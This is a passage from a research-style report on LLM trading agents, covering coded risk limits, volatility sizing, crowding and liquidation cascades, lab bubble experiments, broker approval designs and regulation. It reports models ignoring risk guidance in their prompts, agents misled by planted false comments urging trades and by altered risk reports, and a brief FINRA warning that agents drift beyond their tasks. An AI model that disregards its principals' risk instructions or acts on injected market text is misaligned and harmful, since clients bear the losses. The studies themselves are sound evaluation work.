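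Stops work only if they reach the exchange. Agents in this fleet stated a stop and a target on about 83% of entries, but the software opened each position before adding the protection. During one 48-hour period, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective order. Barton and colleagues therefore propose a single order that opens the position and attaches its protection, so that the exchange rejects the trade if it rejects the stop.

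Such an order would prevent unprotected positions, but it cannot guarantee the exit price. In a crash, the price can jump past a 2% stop, so that the order fills at a loss of 5% or more. The fleet's simulator ignored slippage, so the estimated benefit may be somewhat too high.

### Caps and loss limits

A cap limits how large a trade can be, while a stop limits the planned loss once the trade is open. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Raven-Agent, a trading system for prediction markets that checks every order against five limits in code. It caps the size of each trade, the total of all open positions, and the amount at stake on any one event. It also closes positions that lose more than a fixed share of their cost, and stops opening new ones when the account has fallen too far from its peak.

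The last rule is a limit on drawdown. If a $10,000 account grows to $12,000 and the limit is 20%, new trades stop when the account falls to $9,600. This prevents the agent from betting more after a losing run. The models in the gambling study did poorly when they revised their stakes after losses, so a drawdown limit is a promising remedy for loss chasing, although the study did not test one. The limit doesn't affect positions that are already open, which still need their own stops.

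Coded limits also have a practical advantage over advice because models cannot ignore them. In *Prediction Arena* (Wang et al.), six models each traded $10,000 on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. The models frequently ignored the advice about risk in their prompts, but they could not exceed a coded cap of 15% per market. All six still lost between 16% and 31% of their money.

Raven-Agent did better in a replay of past decisions when the researchers kept the forecasts fixed and changed only the rules for turning them into bets.

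| Betting rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal $10 stakes on every forecast with an apparent edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| Stakes in proportion to the apparent edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, equal $10 stakes | 42 | −4.7% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

Betting more on larger apparent edges was ruinous without the filters, because many of the largest edges were forecasting errors. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* also found that putting a sizing formula in code does not help when the probabilities fed into it are wrong. The profit in the last row was $131 on 42 trades, so a few lucky bets could account for it. The improvement from filtering out bad trades is more modest and also comes from few trades.

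Capping position size also limits gains, because it shrinks winning positions as well as losing ones. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) reports tests of different limits in TradeArena, a system that records what an agent tries to buy and what its risk software allows. A rule-based agent trading three artificial assets earned 24% with 6.5% volatility under a 20% cap on each position and a tight turnover limit. Under a 50% cap and a looser turnover limit, it earned 46% with 10.2% volatility. The tighter limits reduced the return by about half and volatility by about a third.

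Xue compared two unnamed language models on real prices, with and without the risk software, over 52 weekly decisions. The software reduced their largest drawdowns only slightly, from 40% to 38% for one and from 32% to 28% for the other. Both models also lost more money overall with the software. Xue ran each setup once, so the differences could be luck, but they don't support the idea that any cap is better than none.

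### Scaling a position to volatility

A fixed cap has another weakness, since $5,000 in a calm coin is much safer than $5,000 in a wild one. The agents in Barton and colleagues' fleet ignored this difference, but software can correct for it with one division:

largest position = daily swing the owner will accept / the coin's daily volatility.

Suppose the owner of a $10,000 account accepts a typical daily swing of $100, or 1% of the account, on any one position. In the fleet's least volatile group of coins, daily volatility was about 1.5%, so the position limit is $100 / 0.015 = $6,667. In the most volatile group, it was about 8.6%, so the limit is $1,163. The fleet's median position in that group was $5,000, more than four times the limit.

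The limit has to apply to the position's notional value. If the software lowered only the leverage multiple and left the position at $5,000, the account would still swing by about $430 a day.

Barton and colleagues recommend scaling leverage to volatility in the software but give no results from trying it. Recent volatility can be a poor guide to future volatility. The formula allows its largest positions after a quiet day, and those positions may still be open if the market suddenly becomes volatile. A sensible version would add a fixed ceiling that applies however calm the coin has been.

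### When every trade passes but the account is too risky

Now suppose the agent opens $1,163 long positions in five of the most volatile coins. Each position meets the $100 limit. Together they are worth $5,815, so they would also satisfy a rule that total positions cannot exceed the value of the account.

If the coins moved independently, the account's typical daily swing would be $100 × √5, or $224. With a correlation of 0.7 between every pair, it would be

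$100 × √(5 + 20 × 0.7) = $436.

(The 20 is the ten pairs, each counted twice.) The account now swings by 4.4% a day, more than four times what the owner accepted on a single position. To keep the whole account's swing to $100, the software would have to cut each position to about $267. In a crash, when correlations approach one, even positions of that size would be slightly too large.

The same problem appears in TradeArena, where Xue had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro allocate money among 51 US stocks every hour for 40 trading hours. The stocks included Alphabet's two share classes, whose prices had a correlation of 0.994. At one point GPT-5.5 requested positions in the two classes worth 160% of the account, and the risk software allowed 9.5%. Gemini requested 100%, and the software allowed 5.9%. The models mostly justified each stock by its own recent momentum and rarely mentioned diversification.

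The software capped each stock at 8%, which would still allow 16% in Alphabet's two share classes. An agent could also hold 8% in each of six banks, putting almost half the account in one industry. Raven-Agent's cap on each event deals with the most obvious version of this problem, such as several contracts on the same election. Stocks and coins need a limit on the estimated swing of the whole portfolio, and the software has to check that limit before each new order.

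Software can also screen orders for warning signs. Barton and colleagues trained a detector on the text that agents saw and the orders they wrote. It flagged 10% of orders and caught 71 of the 205 that ended in liquidation, compared with 57 for a simpler method using measurable features. About eight out of nine flagged orders would not have ended in liquidation, so blocking them all would stop many harmless trades. Halving their size might be better.

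### Telling agents what the risk software did

When software cuts an order, it can also report the cut to the model, which might place a smaller order next time. Xue tested this with five models trading the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether over 52 weekly decisions. One group of runs received accurate reports of reduced and blocked orders, another received made-up reports in the same format, and a third received none.

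The table gives the total exposure that each model asked for in the last quarter of the test, as a share of its account.

| Model | Accurate reports | Made-up reports | No reports | Return, accurate reports | Return, no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 97% | 97% | −23.2% | −31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 89% | 101% | −30.8% | −24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 107% | 102% | 102% | −12.5% | −30.6% |
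| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 110% | −30.6% | −29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 109% | 117% | −16.9% | −26.6% |

Requested exposure was lower with accurate reports for four of the five models. The average was 91%, compared with 105% without reports, but Gemini accounts for more than half of that difference.

Xue also points out that models receiving accurate reports moved closer to the software's limits as the test went on. This is weak evidence of learning, because requested exposure fell by an average of 48 percentage points with accurate reports and 44 points without any. Something else, perhaps the falling value of the accounts, probably caused most of the decline.

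The returns are even harder to interpret. Gemini with accurate reports lost 30.8% in its first run and 19.9% in its second. That gap is larger than most of the differences in return between runs with accurate reports and runs without reports.

Even with accurate reports, the software still intervened in 69% to 77% of decisions at the end of the test. Reports may make a model's requests more reasonable, but they fell far short of replacing the limits.

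Risk reports can also mislead agents. Xue gave three models false reports of severe risk violations, and all three requested less exposure. GPT-5.5 and Claude also lost more money, but we can't tell from single runs whether the false reports were the cause. An attacker who could alter the reports might be able to make an agent sell or stay out of a market. Xue did not test false reassurance, which could be more dangerous if it led agents to take more risk.

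### Which faults each remedy can reach

Elm and DX Research Group disagree largely because they were trying to fix different faults. The Crystal Ball models could explain bet sizing but did not use it, and a reminder just before the game helped. Barton and colleagues' agents had to make a decision every few minutes or hours for weeks and account for each coin's volatility. Software can do that calculation every time. In KellyBench, some agents wrote correct sizing code and never ran it, so the order process needs to include the calculation rather than rely on the agent to remember it.

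Guidance can help an agent choose a position size below its cap, since the right bet is often much smaller than the cap or zero. An agent limited to 5% per trade can still lose nearly everything through a long series of bad 5% bets. An agent that understands it has no edge can stay out of the market, as GPT-5.4 nearly did in its penny-betting KellyBench run. Guidance can also describe client needs that can't be expressed as one number, such as those of someone who will need the money for a house in six months.

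The two remedies can interfere with each other if the limits appear in the prompt. In the group's earlier fleet, some agents treated a maximum allocation as a recommended one. It is probably safer to describe the client's goals and tolerance for loss in the prompt and leave the numerical limits to the software.

Neither remedy improves an agent's forecasts. Smaller bets rescued Gemini and Grok in the Crystal Ball game because those models had a slight edge after accounting for the size of market moves. In the crypto fleet, limits on position size would mainly have slowed the losses.

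An experiment could compare the two remedies by giving the same model four kinds of account: one with a guide to bet sizing, one with coded limits on volatility and total risk, one with both, and one with neither. Accounts without the guide should get an unrelated text of equal length. Researchers would assign accounts at random and use many market periods.

The software should record each order before and after any reduction. If agents with the guide rarely hit the limits, the guide is preventing most oversized positions. If they start with modest orders but hit the limits more often after several hundred decisions, the guide's effect has faded. The records would also show whether agents ask for larger positions when they know that software will cut them, which none of these studies tested.

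## What happens when many agents hold the same positions

The limits described so far protect one account at a time. A $2,000 position is a small bet for a $10,000 account. But if a thousand accounts hold the same position, somebody has to buy $2 million worth when they all sell. Tests of a single agent cannot show how likely agents are to take the same positions, or what happens to prices when they do.

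### A cascade with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 agents have $10,000 each, and each buys perpetual futures on 20 units of a coin priced at $100. Every position has a notional value of $2,000, so effective leverage is only 0.2x. The agents use isolated margin and choose different leverage multiples. With a maintenance margin of 1.25%, the exchange liquidates them at these prices:

| Agents | Chosen leverage | Margin each | Liquidation price | Total coins to sell |
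|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20x | $100 | $96.20 | 4,000 |
| 300 | 10x | $200 | $91.14 | 6,000 |
| 500 | 5x | $400 | $81.01 | 10,000 |

Suppose also that every 1,000 coins sold pushes the price down by $1.

Bad news takes the price from $100 to $95. The exchange liquidates the 20x positions, and those sales push the price to $91. That is just low enough to liquidate the 10x positions, which takes the price to $85. The 5x positions survive, so the cascade stops, but the forced sales have turned a 5% fall into a 15% fall.

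No single account looks alarming. The liquidated agents lost their margin, which was 1% or 2% of their money, and the survivors are down 3%.

The outcome depends heavily on the details. If the news had taken the price to $96 instead of $95, the cascade would have stopped at $92. If the market had been half as deep, so that selling 1,000 coins moved the price by $2, the same news would have led to everyone being liquidated and the price falling to $55.

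Moderate leverage makes cascades rarer, but they can be larger if everyone chooses the same multiple. If all 1,000 agents had used 5x, the fall to $95 would have liquidated nobody. A fall to $81 would have liquidated all of them at once and taken the price to $61.

Stop-loss orders can have the same effect. In Barton and colleagues' fleet, the bracket that helped individual accounts put a stop 2% below the entry price. If all 1,000 agents had that stop, a fall to $98 would trigger 20,000 sales and push the price to $78. Real agents buy at different times and prices, so their stops would be more spread out, but a rule that protects one account may still harm the market if everyone adopts it.

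Agents that trade without borrowing may still rush to sell, but no exchange forces them to. An experiment without borrowing can therefore show whether agents crowd into the same trade, but not whether this leads to forced selling.

### Why agents might make the same trade

Agents that run the same model with the same prompt and the same news are likely to reach similar answers. The software around them can make those answers even more similar, as the displayed list of coins did in Barton and colleagues' second fleet.

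Using different models may help less than hoped. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the asset's true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trade that responded to the gap between price and true value, then measured how closely the remainders matched across models.

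If the leftover parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the average over N agents has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as agents join the market. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term, ρσ², at 0.010. By this formula, the average trade of 1,000 agents would swing about 69% as much as one agent's trade, compared with 3% if the agents were independent.

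The correlation was higher between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no detectable difference. This evidence is limited because seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. Weaker models may also give noisier answers, which would lower their correlations even if they had the same leanings. The leftover part of a trade is not always a mistake, since two good analysts might respond to a trend in the same way.

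### Crowding in the memecoin fleet

The best field evidence comes from Barton and colleagues' fleet of memecoin-trading agents. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. Agents made 441 purchases in the peak minute.

The agents could sell just as quickly. Barton and colleagues counted 438 sales of another token, POOPCOIN, when agents abandoned it, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales.

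The group also recorded 3,878 "sell cascades", each with at least ten accounts selling within ten minutes. That threshold is low for a fleet this size, which made about 300,000 trades in 21 days, or roughly 100 every ten minutes. If half were sales, a popular token could easily reach ten sellers without any agent reacting to the others. Buyers were also active most of the time, as 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both purchases and sales.

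The agents' portfolios grew more alike during the event. For each pair of agents, Barton and colleagues divided the number of tokens both held by the number at least one held. Two agents that each held three tokens, two of them shared, would score 2/4, or 0.5. The average over all pairs rose from 0.304 to 0.473.

Some of this rise may have nothing to do with the agents' reasoning, because the organisers kept eliminating tokens. If agents picked three tokens at random, their average overlap would be 0.16 with 12 tokens to choose from and 0.37 with six.

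The fleet was also close to a worst case for crowding, because thousands of copies of one Qwen3 model were choosing among a dozen tokens. The rush into FEET is unlikely to be chance, but the shared model, the rising price or users who told their agents to buy could have caused it. People also rush into memecoins, and the study has no human group in the same market for comparison.

These agents could not borrow, so all their selling was voluntary. The group's second fleet used leverage, but mostly with simulated money, where closing a position cannot move market prices.

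### Do agents create bubbles?

Economists study bubbles with a standard laboratory market in which people trade a single stock over many rounds. Cash earns 5% interest per round, and a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. The average dividend is 0.7, and 0.7/0.05 = 14, so a share is worth 14. The organisers also buy back every share for 14 at the end. People still tend to bid the price far above 14 before it crashes.

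In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this market at Caltech with 19 groups of people and with groups of 20 copies of one model. The models mostly kept the price much closer to 14 than the people did. Ouyang and Sui used almost the same market in *Dissecting AI Trading*, but on average their agents produced a bubble and then a fall. The table shows how far prices typically were from 14 (the root mean square gap).

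| Traders | Caltech | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | not tested |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | not tested | 0.03 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear in both studies, and their typical errors were about six times as large in the second. The second market ran for 20 rounds instead of 30 and used a differently worded prompt, and either difference could be responsible. A model that prices an asset sensibly in one experiment may therefore produce a bubble in another. All these models are now old, and an update can change the result considerably, as it did between the two versions of Llama.

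Ouyang and Sui told the agents in the prompt that the share was always worth exactly 14, so ignorance of its value does not explain the bubbles. During bubbles, the agents wrote more often that the price was too high but that they could sell to a later buyer, which is a well-known reason people buy into bubbles.

Mixing models had uneven effects. When half the traders in Ouyang and Sui's markets ran another model, the typical error fell from 10.3 to 7.3 for GPT-4o-mini but rose from 0.2 to 2.9 for Llama 3.3. The steadier model reduced the bubble in some pairings, but in others the speculators still pulled prices up. Henning and colleagues put six models together in three markets, and one of the three had a clear bubble, though it peaked lower than in the human markets.

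Prompts also affected the price. The average price in Ouyang and Sui's comparison appears to have been about 17 with the ordinary prompt. It rose to about 22 when every agent was encouraged to chase trends, and fell to 14.7 when every agent was advised to focus on the share's underlying value. A single sentence copied into many trading firms' prompts could therefore move a whole market.

Neither study allowed borrowing, so buyers could push prices up only with their own cash, and a falling price could not force anyone to sell. The agents also could not sell short, so those who thought the price was too high could sell only the shares they owned. Leverage would probably make the bubbles larger and the crashes faster, but these experiments cannot show by how much.

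### Copying other traders

Agents can also end up in the same positions by copying each other. Hansen and Lee (2026) tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals, replacing the people with four older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

The asset in the experiment is eventually worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time and can see earlier trades. Herding means following those trades regardless of one's own hint. In the version where herding can be profitable, the professionals herded in about 6% of decisions and the models never did. The models followed their own hint 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

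This restraint was partly a mistake. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude valued the asset at 70 if its hint was good and 30 if its hint was bad, as though the earlier trades contained no information. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way.

When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, the models herded in 47% of decisions. They took about 58% of the profitable opportunities to herd, compared with about 10% for the professionals. The models' average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. Trading firms would have an obvious reason to add similar guidance, so the result with the plain prompt may not describe the agents they use.

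The experiment also leaves out shared information, a major source of crowding. Each trader in it got a separate hint, but agents that read the same news could all place the same trade even if they ignored each other.

Every trade in this experiment was for a single unit, with no borrowing, so the results show the direction of trades but not how large they would be or whether they would lead to forced selling.

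### When the shared information is wrong

Ross and colleagues tested what happens when agents do share their information. They simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. In each run, copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", which placed random orders.

When the agents had a roughly accurate estimate of the true value, the price stayed closer to that value as more of them traded. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value, kept the price closest, with an average error of 1.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded more cautiously and had an average error of 2.10. Large correlated trades can therefore make the price more accurate if the traders are right about the value.

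The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100. An agent that believes the comments will value the asset at 92 to 96, so it will sell when it should buy.

In markets with only agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its level in markets with only noise traders. The agents placed all their orders in the right direction when the commentary was ordinary and mixed, but with the false comments, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet.

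The most capable of the three models did worst, which fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Each market contained only one model, so the experiment does not test whether correlation between different models causes instability. The comments also contained both bad news and instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the test resembles a successful manipulation attempt more than an ordinary market scare.

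The danger in this experiment arose because false information reached every agent while agents made up much of the market. The damage was smaller when agents were only a small share of the traders. Using a mixture of models would not necessarily have helped, because they could all have read the same false comments.

Ross and colleagues describe limits on the agents' cash and holdings but do not mention borrowing, so none of these experiments tests the cascade in the invented example, where a price fall forces agents to sell.

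### What central banks expect and what they have seen

Most official statements are forecasts. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take "increasingly correlated positions" and behave alike in a crisis. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*.

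The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has also warned that shared models and data could amplify herding in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. In November 2026, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr pointed to traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

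The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) noted "little evidence" that financial firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. Firms held back partly because they considered these systems too unpredictable. The committee expected the risks to grow as firms used more AI.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October. Of the firms that answered in full, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, while only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they do not show how much money agents trade. In November, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

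The closest real event is the Flash Crash of 2010, which predates language models. Ross and colleagues cite it as a case in which trading algorithms with similar rules helped to briefly erase nearly $1 trillion of market value. The crash shows that automated traders can destabilise a large market together, but those programs were far faster and simpler than today's agents.

In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about both growing leverage in financial markets and the risks of frontier AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models FSB chairs letter to G20* (2026). The two risks would combine if agents came to hold a large share of leveraged positions.

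The Board has since published 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, including ones on testing and management oversight. Good practice within each firm may not be enough. The Bank's committee warned that agents could destabilise markets even if each one worked as intended. In the invented cascade, too, every agent held a small position and none malfunctioned.

*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes the Bank's plans to test for herding among AI agents. The Bank's Project Logos, run with the Bank for International Settlements, puts AI portfolio managers into simulated markets. If those managers can borrow, the project could measure how much forced selling adds to an ordinary price fall.

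## What follows for people who hand accounts to agents

An investor no longer needs technical skill to hand an account to an agent. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood let customers connect outside agents to its trading system, and in September it announced agents that run inside its app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes customers choosing a model, such as GPT-6 Luna or Claude Opus 4.8, and giving it instructions in plain English.

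According to the comparison site Finder, about 200,000 customers have opened accounts for agents and have traded more than $1.6 billion through them. That is about $8,000 per customer, so many are probably still experimenting. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, but Robinhood (2026) describes the same figure as uses of its tools, which include price lookups.

### What brokers let agents do

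Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account. Its in-app agents ask the client to approve each trade, unless the client turns approvals off. Not every customer with an outside agent has the approval setting yet. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation. Agents could buy only shares at first. Finder reports that they can now also trade options and crypto, but not futures or options strategies that combine several contracts. (An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a set price until a set date.)

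Public, another US broker, asks for approval only once. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the client types instructions, an AI model turns them into transactions, and the client confirms them. The software then carries out the transactions whenever the conditions are met, without advance warning, until someone stops it. In an example from FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, the software buys a put option (which gains value when prices fall) if a measure of market volatility reaches 25. Public's product is closer to a standing order than to the agents in Alpha Arena, because the client's instructions determine the trades.

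The German bank Scalable Capital requires clients to approve orders in its app before they go through, according to its *Agentic Investing*. Hong (2026) reports in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* that agents also cannot make payments or withdraw money. At Interactive Brokers, a model can only draft an order for the client to submit, and drafts "never become orders automatically", according to the company's *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*.

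| Broker | Approval by the client | What agents can trade or prepare | Limits the broker describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | each trade, but the client can turn this off | shares, options, crypto | only money in the separate account; optional limit on trade size |
| Public | once, when activating the agent | shares, options, crypto | none on size or losses |
| Scalable Capital | each trade | shares, funds, derivatives | no payments or withdrawals |
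| Interactive Brokers | client submits each order | drafts in several asset classes | agent cannot send orders |

None of the four has said clearly in public whether an agent can use borrowed money. The closest is Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release. It allowed for margin accounts, in which the broker lends the client money to trade, and warned testers that they could lose more than they had put in. Those terms do not apply to customers, but anyone opening an agent account should check whether it is a margin account.

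### What an approval step misses

Approval applies to new orders, but much of an agent's risk comes from positions it decides to keep. When Claude traded bitcoin at 20x leverage in Alpha Arena, a client with approvals turned on would have seen one request and none of the 443 later decisions to hold.

Requiring approval can also delay an exit. If the price falls while the client is asleep, the agent can't sell until the client wakes up and approves the order. The client can avoid this delay by approving a stop-loss along with the original order.

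Frequent trading makes approving each trade impractical. Robinhood's testers could create automations that ran every minute, or 390 times in a normal US trading day. A client who received even a tenth as many approval requests would soon approve them without reading them or turn approvals off.

A limit on the size of each trade has a similar gap. An agent that can spend $500 at a time can still put $10,000 into one stock with 20 orders. The separate account is a stronger protection because it limits the total. Someone with $100,000 in savings who gives an agent $5,000, with no borrowing and no short options, can lose at most 5% of those savings, as long as they don't keep refilling the account.

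Leverage can wipe out a position before the client or the agent looks at it again. Some agents in Barton and colleagues' second fleet ran only every four hours. In the earlier example, a 3.8% fall liquidates a 20x long position, and prices in the fleet's most volatile group of coins typically moved about 3.5% in four hours. If prices move randomly, there is roughly a one in four chance that the exchange will close a 20x long position in those coins before the agent's next decision.

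### A perfect record from a ruinous strategy

Clients often judge an agent by its results so far, and some dangerous strategies produce excellent results for months. Suppose an agent stakes the whole account every week on a trade with a 99% chance of gaining 1% and a 1% chance of losing everything. The average weekly return is

0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 100% = −0.01%.

The strategy loses money on average and will almost certainly ruin the account eventually, but it has a 77% chance (0.99²⁶) of getting through 26 weeks without a loss.

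| Time | Chance the account survives | Gain if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 77% | 30% |
| 1 year | 59% | 68% |
| 3 years | 21% | 372% |
| 5 years | 7% | 1,229% |

After six months, three out of four clients with this agent would have a 30% gain and no losing week. Their returns would not vary from week to week, so measures based on past volatility, including the Sharpe ratio, would make their accounts look perfectly safe.

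Six months without ruin is weak evidence that an account is safe. If the true chance of ruin were 11% a week, about one account in 20 would still survive 26 weeks, so at the usual 95% confidence level the client cannot rule out a weekly risk of almost 11%. Showing that the risk is below 1% a week would take 299 weeks without ruin, or nearly six years, and the broker would have replaced the model many times by then.

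Even a real edge would not justify staking everything. If the weekly chance of total loss were only 0.5%, the trade would make money on average, and the Kelly stake would be

0.995 − 0.005/0.01 = 49.5% of the account.

A Kelly bettor's money would grow by about 0.15% a week, which looks poor next to an agent that stakes the whole account and gains 1% in most weeks. Over six months, the reckless agent would beat the Kelly bettor 88% of the time.

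Selling put options can produce this pattern. The seller collects a small fee for protecting someone against a price fall and usually keeps it, but owes a large sum in a crash. Holding a highly leveraged position without a stop can have a similar effect in a calm market. eCommerceNews describes a milder case among Public's example instructions, in which an agent earns $5,000 a month by selling covered calls. A covered call gives someone else the right to buy a stock the client owns. The client receives a fee and gives up some of the gains, but keeps nearly all the risk of a fall.

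A client can learn more from the agent's positions than from its profits. In particular, the client can use the positions to work out what would happen to the account if its main holdings fell 20% overnight, and looking at one large position is enough to do this.

### Mistaken transfers and oversized bets

In one reported case, an agent sent about $250,000 by mistake instead of a small tip. This was a different fault from making an oversized bet, though the story has become a standard warning about agents that control money.

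The transfer was a mistake regardless of what the market did next. Anyone could see this by comparing the intended amount with the amount sent, and a spending limit or a confirmation screen would probably have prevented it. An oversized bet is harder to identify as a mistake because it may be exactly what the agent intended, and it may even make money. The client has to compare the bet's size with the agent's edge and with the amount of risk the client had agreed to take.

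Mistaken transfers and oversized trades also need different remedies. Scalable Capital's ban on payments prevents the transfers but does not limit the size of a trade. Public's agents can move money as well as trade, so its clients have to guard against both faults. Some cases are hard to classify, such as the malformed order that staked nearly all of Kimi's money in KellyBench.

Under the brokers' terms, the client bears the loss in either case. Robinhood tells customers that they "assume all risk" for an agent's orders, and says in *Put institutional power to work* that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can compare what a client asked for with what the agent did. That could help after a garbled order, but much less when the agent traded aggressively because the client asked it to.

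Public's agreement goes further, excluding damages for lost profits and limiting most other claims to what the client paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For a client who paid nothing, that limit is zero. Clients also agree to cover Public's costs if their use of the service leads to a claim against the company.

These terms may not settle every dispute. US securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with it, so a client cannot sign away a broker's duties under that law. It is harder to say which duties a broker has when an agent makes the trades.

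### Which rules apply

Regulation Best Interest requires US brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade or a strategy. According to Roberts, Robinhood argues that hosting an agent is not financial advice and that following the agent's suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. If regulators accept this, the duty does not apply, and only the client has to consider whether a bet is too large.

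The comparison is reasonable for an agent the client brings from elsewhere. It is weaker for one in the broker's own app, where Robinhood chooses the available models and supplies the tools and much of the data. The information the software displays can steer an agent's choices, as the list of coins did in Barton and colleagues' second fleet. One of Robinhood's optional data feeds detects "viral" stocks, and an agent that reads it may well buy more volatile shares, even if nobody at Robinhood recommends them.

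European law has a similar gap. Firms that give advice or manage a portfolio must assess whether an investment suits the client. When a client places their own order for a complex product, such as a derivative, the firm only has to check that the client has the knowledge and experience to understand it. If the client uses an agent, the firm checks the client's knowledge even though the model chooses the trades.

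Other rules apply whether a person or an agent makes the decision. The US Market Access Rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors. It would probably stop an agent from ordering a thousand times what the account can cover. But it exists to protect brokers and markets, so it does not stop a client from putting everything they own into one volatile stock.

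Limits on leverage bind agents and people alike, but they vary widely:

| Product and place | Usual maximum for retail clients |
|---|---|
| Shares in an ordinary US margin account | 2x at purchase |
| Contracts for difference on major stock indices, EU and UK | 20x |
| Contracts for difference on single shares, EU and UK | 5x |
| Contracts for difference on crypto, EU | 2x |
| Bitcoin perpetual futures on Hyperliquid | 40x |

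A contract for difference pays the change in an asset's price without the client owning the asset. The European rules also prevent clients from losing more than the money in their account. The UK went further and banned the sale of crypto derivatives to retail clients from January 2021.

A leverage cap does not ensure sensible bets. In the Crystal Ball game, the four standard models' average stock bets ranged from 6.9x to 11.9x leverage. An ordinary US margin account would have allowed none of these averages, while the European cap on index contracts would have allowed all of them. The EU caps also exclude some leveraged certificates that banks issue as securities, so clients cannot assume that every product on a European platform has the same protection.

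These rules cover an agent run by the client least when it trades on a decentralised exchange like Hyperliquid. No broker assesses the client or screens the orders, and the client may not be able to identify anyone to complain to. If the same agent traded through a regulated broker, leverage caps and order checks would still apply, but the duty to give suitable advice probably would not.

### What regulators have said about agents

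In June 2026, seven Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent 13 questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a broker keeps all its duties when a client uses an outside agent, when an AI developer would have to register as an adviser, and whether the SEC had required limits on positions or order sizes. They wanted answers by 31 July, but the blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August.

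The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, seems to favour waiting before writing detailed rules. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he praised the agency for giving new electronic trading systems room to develop in the 1990s before settling on a framework. If the SEC waits, today's clients may learn what protection they have only after someone loses money and sues.

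FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, warned in a report published on 7 December 2026 that agents can drift beyond their intended task and compound their own errors. Its suggested safeguards for brokerage firms include detailed logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no agent access to trading or payment systems. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) covers the report.

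That advice is in tension with products designed to let agents trade, but it concerns how firms supervise AI, and FINRA has not banned agents that customers run. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that its observations on agents create no new requirements and reminds firms that existing rules still apply when they use AI.

Regulators in the UK and EU have also mostly relied on existing rules. In September 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said it did not plan extra regulations for AI, and pointed to existing duties such as seeking good outcomes for retail customers. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, said in 2024 that investment firms remain responsible for decisions made with AI, including with tools they buy from others. Both positions apply less clearly to an agent that the client chose and connected than to AI used by a firm.

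### What developers ask of their models

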